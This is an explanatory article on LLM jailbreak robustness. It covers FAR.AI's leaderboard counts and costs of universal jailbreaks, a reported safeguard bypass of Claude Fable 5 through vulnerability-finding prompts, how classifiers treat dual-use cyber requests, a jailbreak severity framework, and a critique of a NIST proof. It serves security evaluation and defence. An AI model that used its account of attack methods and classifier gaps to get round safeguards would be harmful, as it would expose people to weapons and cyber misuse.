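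| Domain | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 100 | 90 | 99 | 82 |
| Chemical | 100 | 1 | 1 | 39 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| Explosives | 100 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyber | 100 | 88 | 0 | 0 |

Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. It found some in every other domain on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose software blocked fewer than half of the direct requests in those domains and often none. This fits the researchers' view that a model needs separate filters as well as its own training, but does not prove it, because the blocking rates are for direct requests and a filter may behave differently on jailbreaks. The search also found no universal jailbreaks for explosives on GPT-5.6 Sol, although its software blocked few explosives requests in advance, so the model's own refusals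 or a check on its answers must have stopped the attacks.

### What it costs to find one

Random search cost Timm and colleagues an average of about $58 per universal jailbreak found on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's post for general readers, gives a lower figure of $24 for cyber requests alone on Grok 4.5.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so the researchers also estimated the cost of finding the first. They multiply the price of an attempt by the number of attempts per attack and the number of attacks tried, then raise the result if the successful attacks resemble one another. To measure this resemblance, they compute an effective number of successes

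$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_v w_v\right)^2}{\sum_u\sum_v w_u\,w_v\,\rho_{uv}}$$

where $w_v$ is the chance that attack v passes all the checks, and $\rho_{uv}$ is the number of techniques that attacks u and v have in common divided by the number that appear in either. Techniques that every attack uses don't count. Suppose ten attacks have equal weights. If they have nothing in common, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 10. If they are identical, it is 1. If each pair has an overlap of 0.5, it is 100/55, or 1.8, and the estimated cost is 5.5 times as high as for ten unrelated attacks.

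By this measure, cyber is the most expensive of the four vulnerable domains on Grok 4.5, at $206, although it was the cheapest by the simpler measure. The correction is debatable, because someone who picks attacks at random from a fixed list needs the same number of tries on average whether or not the successful ones are similar. The corrected figure is more useful for estimating how the model would fare against a different list, or how easily its developer could fix it.

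For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is only a lower limit of about $14,200. This limit is the same for every domain without a universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5, even though the models' prices differ, so it depends more on the size of the test than on the model.

Finding nothing in 1,000 random attacks also leaves room for many jailbreaks. If a share q of all combinations worked, the chance of missing them all would be

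$$(1-q)^{1000}$$

which is about 5% when q is 0.3%. A share just below that would be consistent with the result, and 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

The attacks were static, meaning that the program, unlike PAIR, didn't revise a prompt after a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live model because these methods cost more, but say they can be particularly effective against the most robust models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found ways to jailbreak every frontier model it tested. Safeguards had still improved, as the time needed to find a jailbreak had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours on some models within six months. More capable models were hardly more resistant, and Davies attributes the improvement to engineering investment.

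FAR.AI's automatic judge also missed 23.6% of the answers that people considered successful jailbreaks. If it missed them at the same rate for every attack, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured success rate of 75%. The counts for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low. The judge's misses are unlikely to explain the zeros, because the researchers found no successful jailbreaks when they manually checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models. They didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate, or how much they would help an attacker.

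All 360 requests were harmful, so Claude Fable 5's record tells us nothing about how many harmless questions it turns away.

The same is true of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard. Under the standard, companies should ensure that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks works reliably in the five domains. A model that fails has weaker defences than those already in use at other companies, but one that passes may still be open to other attacks. The standard covers only the worst kinds of misuse, so it doesn't apply to the fraudulent parcel message.

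The public record of jailbreaks is also incomplete. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (who runs FAR.AI) describe confidentiality agreements that keep researchers from publishing their findings and usage policies that forbid the testing itself.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker that tests newer models on 17 benchmarks, including one on chemical and biological risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that safeguards against those risks weakened under sustained pressure. This fits the concern that testing with a fixed list of attacks underestimates what a persistent attacker can do.

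### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A month before FAR.AI tested it, Claude Fable 5 was the subject of a dispute about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

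According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the model's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work.

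The government evidently took the report more seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic "remediates the safety issue", according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in calling the problem minor, and its post doesn't include the prompt. But its claim about weaker models is specific, and anyone with the Amazon report could check it.

The controls ended on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The software passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities, so users may still get much the same help unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards block the request.

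FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, so its result applies to the model with the new classifier. The result wouldn't have settled the dispute anyway, because FAR.AI chose requests with little legitimate use, while programmers routinely look for flaws in software.

### The same words from attacker and defender

Suppose someone pastes in a program and asks the model to find its security flaws. The author of the program might send this prompt, and so might a thief who has stolen the code. For a prompt x, the odds that an attacker sent it are

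$$\frac{P(\text{attacker}\mid x)}{P(\text{defender}\mid x)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{attacker})}{P(x\mid\text{defender})}\times\frac{P(\text{attacker})}{P(\text{defender})}$$

If both are equally likely to use these words, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the operator learns nothing new from the prompt. A detector that gets only such prompts would have an AUC of 0.5, no matter how large its model or how good its training data.

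A detector of attack style doesn't help here, because a plain request for a code review isn't disguised. A harm detector can judge the request by its subject, but it can only block it for everyone or allow it for everyone.

In a later post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. The first is prohibited requests, such as those for ransomware. "High-risk dual use" includes writing exploits, which professional testers do with permission. "Low-risk dual use" includes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find. Benign requests include debugging and fixing known flaws. Fable 5's classifiers should block the first two groups and allow the last. They also block much of the third group as a "safety margin", which amounts to a lower threshold for blocking.

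For vulnerability finding, the correct group for a request depends on facts that are not in the prompt. Anthropic wants to block the discovery of flaws that no other widely available model can find. Applying this rule before Fable 5 answers would require knowing how hard the flaw is to find and what other companies' models can do that month. Checking the answer would help in judging how hard the flaw is to find, but it wouldn't show whether other models could find it.

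The distinction between a direct request and a jailbreak also becomes unclear. The code-review prompt is worded as a direct request, and it is not harmful if the sender owns the code. But if it gets past the classifier, its result makes it a jailbreak, because the user got help that the company meant to withhold. Anthropic calls a prompt that gets only into the safety margin a "minor jailbreak", so the label depends on where the company has set its threshold.

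Knowing more about the sender would help more than reading the prompt better. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from misuse in who is doing it and with what authorisation, and it expects to block high-risk work until it can limit access to people it knows. An operator could also use an account's history, since a plain request means something different after a run of failed attacks.

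### Rating a jailbreak by what it gives the attacker

The Fable 5 dispute would have been easier to resolve if the company and the government had agreed on how to judge a jailbreak's severity. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari notes that it concerns attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. It has four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes as follows.

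| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | Close to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work |
| Ease of deployment | Needs steering by a skilled person | A novice can automate the work with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs large spending, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

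The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood, and together they give a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits the influence of the others. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then.

The draft closely resembles a scale that Anthropic proposed in July, which assigns the lowest level to any jailbreak that gives no capability gain. If Anthropic's account is right, the Fable 5 bypass would rate at or near zero on both. Ratings on both scales also change with time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw that month would have rated as severe, but the same output would score zero today because every scanner can find it.

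None of the scores depends on what the prompt looks like. A plain question that a classifier misses could score 3 for both deployment and discovery, while a GCG suffix that took weeks to compute might score 0 for discovery. FAR.AI's results cover only part of the scale. Its costs are evidence about discovery and its count of domains is evidence about scope, but it didn't measure capability gain, so the leaderboard doesn't show how severe Grok 4.5's 448 jailbreaks are.

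### A proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that no company can block every jailbreak. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. In June 2026, NIST summarised his result as showing that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

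The proof concerns the length of computer programs. For any number n, there are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Vassilev shows that a policy must block infinitely many prompts, since one can always lengthen a forbidden prompt with harmless text. The statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits" is therefore true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

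A program could go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which a checker accepts a proof that outputting it takes a program of more than n bits. This search program has a fixed part, plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down n. If n is 1,000,000 and the fixed part takes 10,000 bits, the search program is about 10,020 bits long. If it ever output a prompt, a program of about 10,020 bits would have output something proved to need more than a million. This is a contradiction, so the checker never accepts such a proof, although the claim is often true.

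This is a sound argument about what a checker can prove, but it doesn't establish NIST's conclusion. The fact that the checker can't prove is about program length, not whether a prompt is harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts in the argument. A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample, because it is finite and no attack can pass it, though it is useless. A proof that some jailbreak always gets through would have to rely on the assumption that the system still answers useful questions.

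Vassilev's practical claim is still plausible, because testers have repeatedly broken the models they were given enough time to attack. But even a correct proof would not show how long the search takes, and his argument includes no method for finding a prompt. He suggests that companies keep testing and updating their safeguards until a new jailbreak costs more than attackers can afford. FAR.AI's figures are an early attempt to measure that cost. Almost anyone could pay $58, while $14,200 would deter a casual user but not a criminal group or a government.
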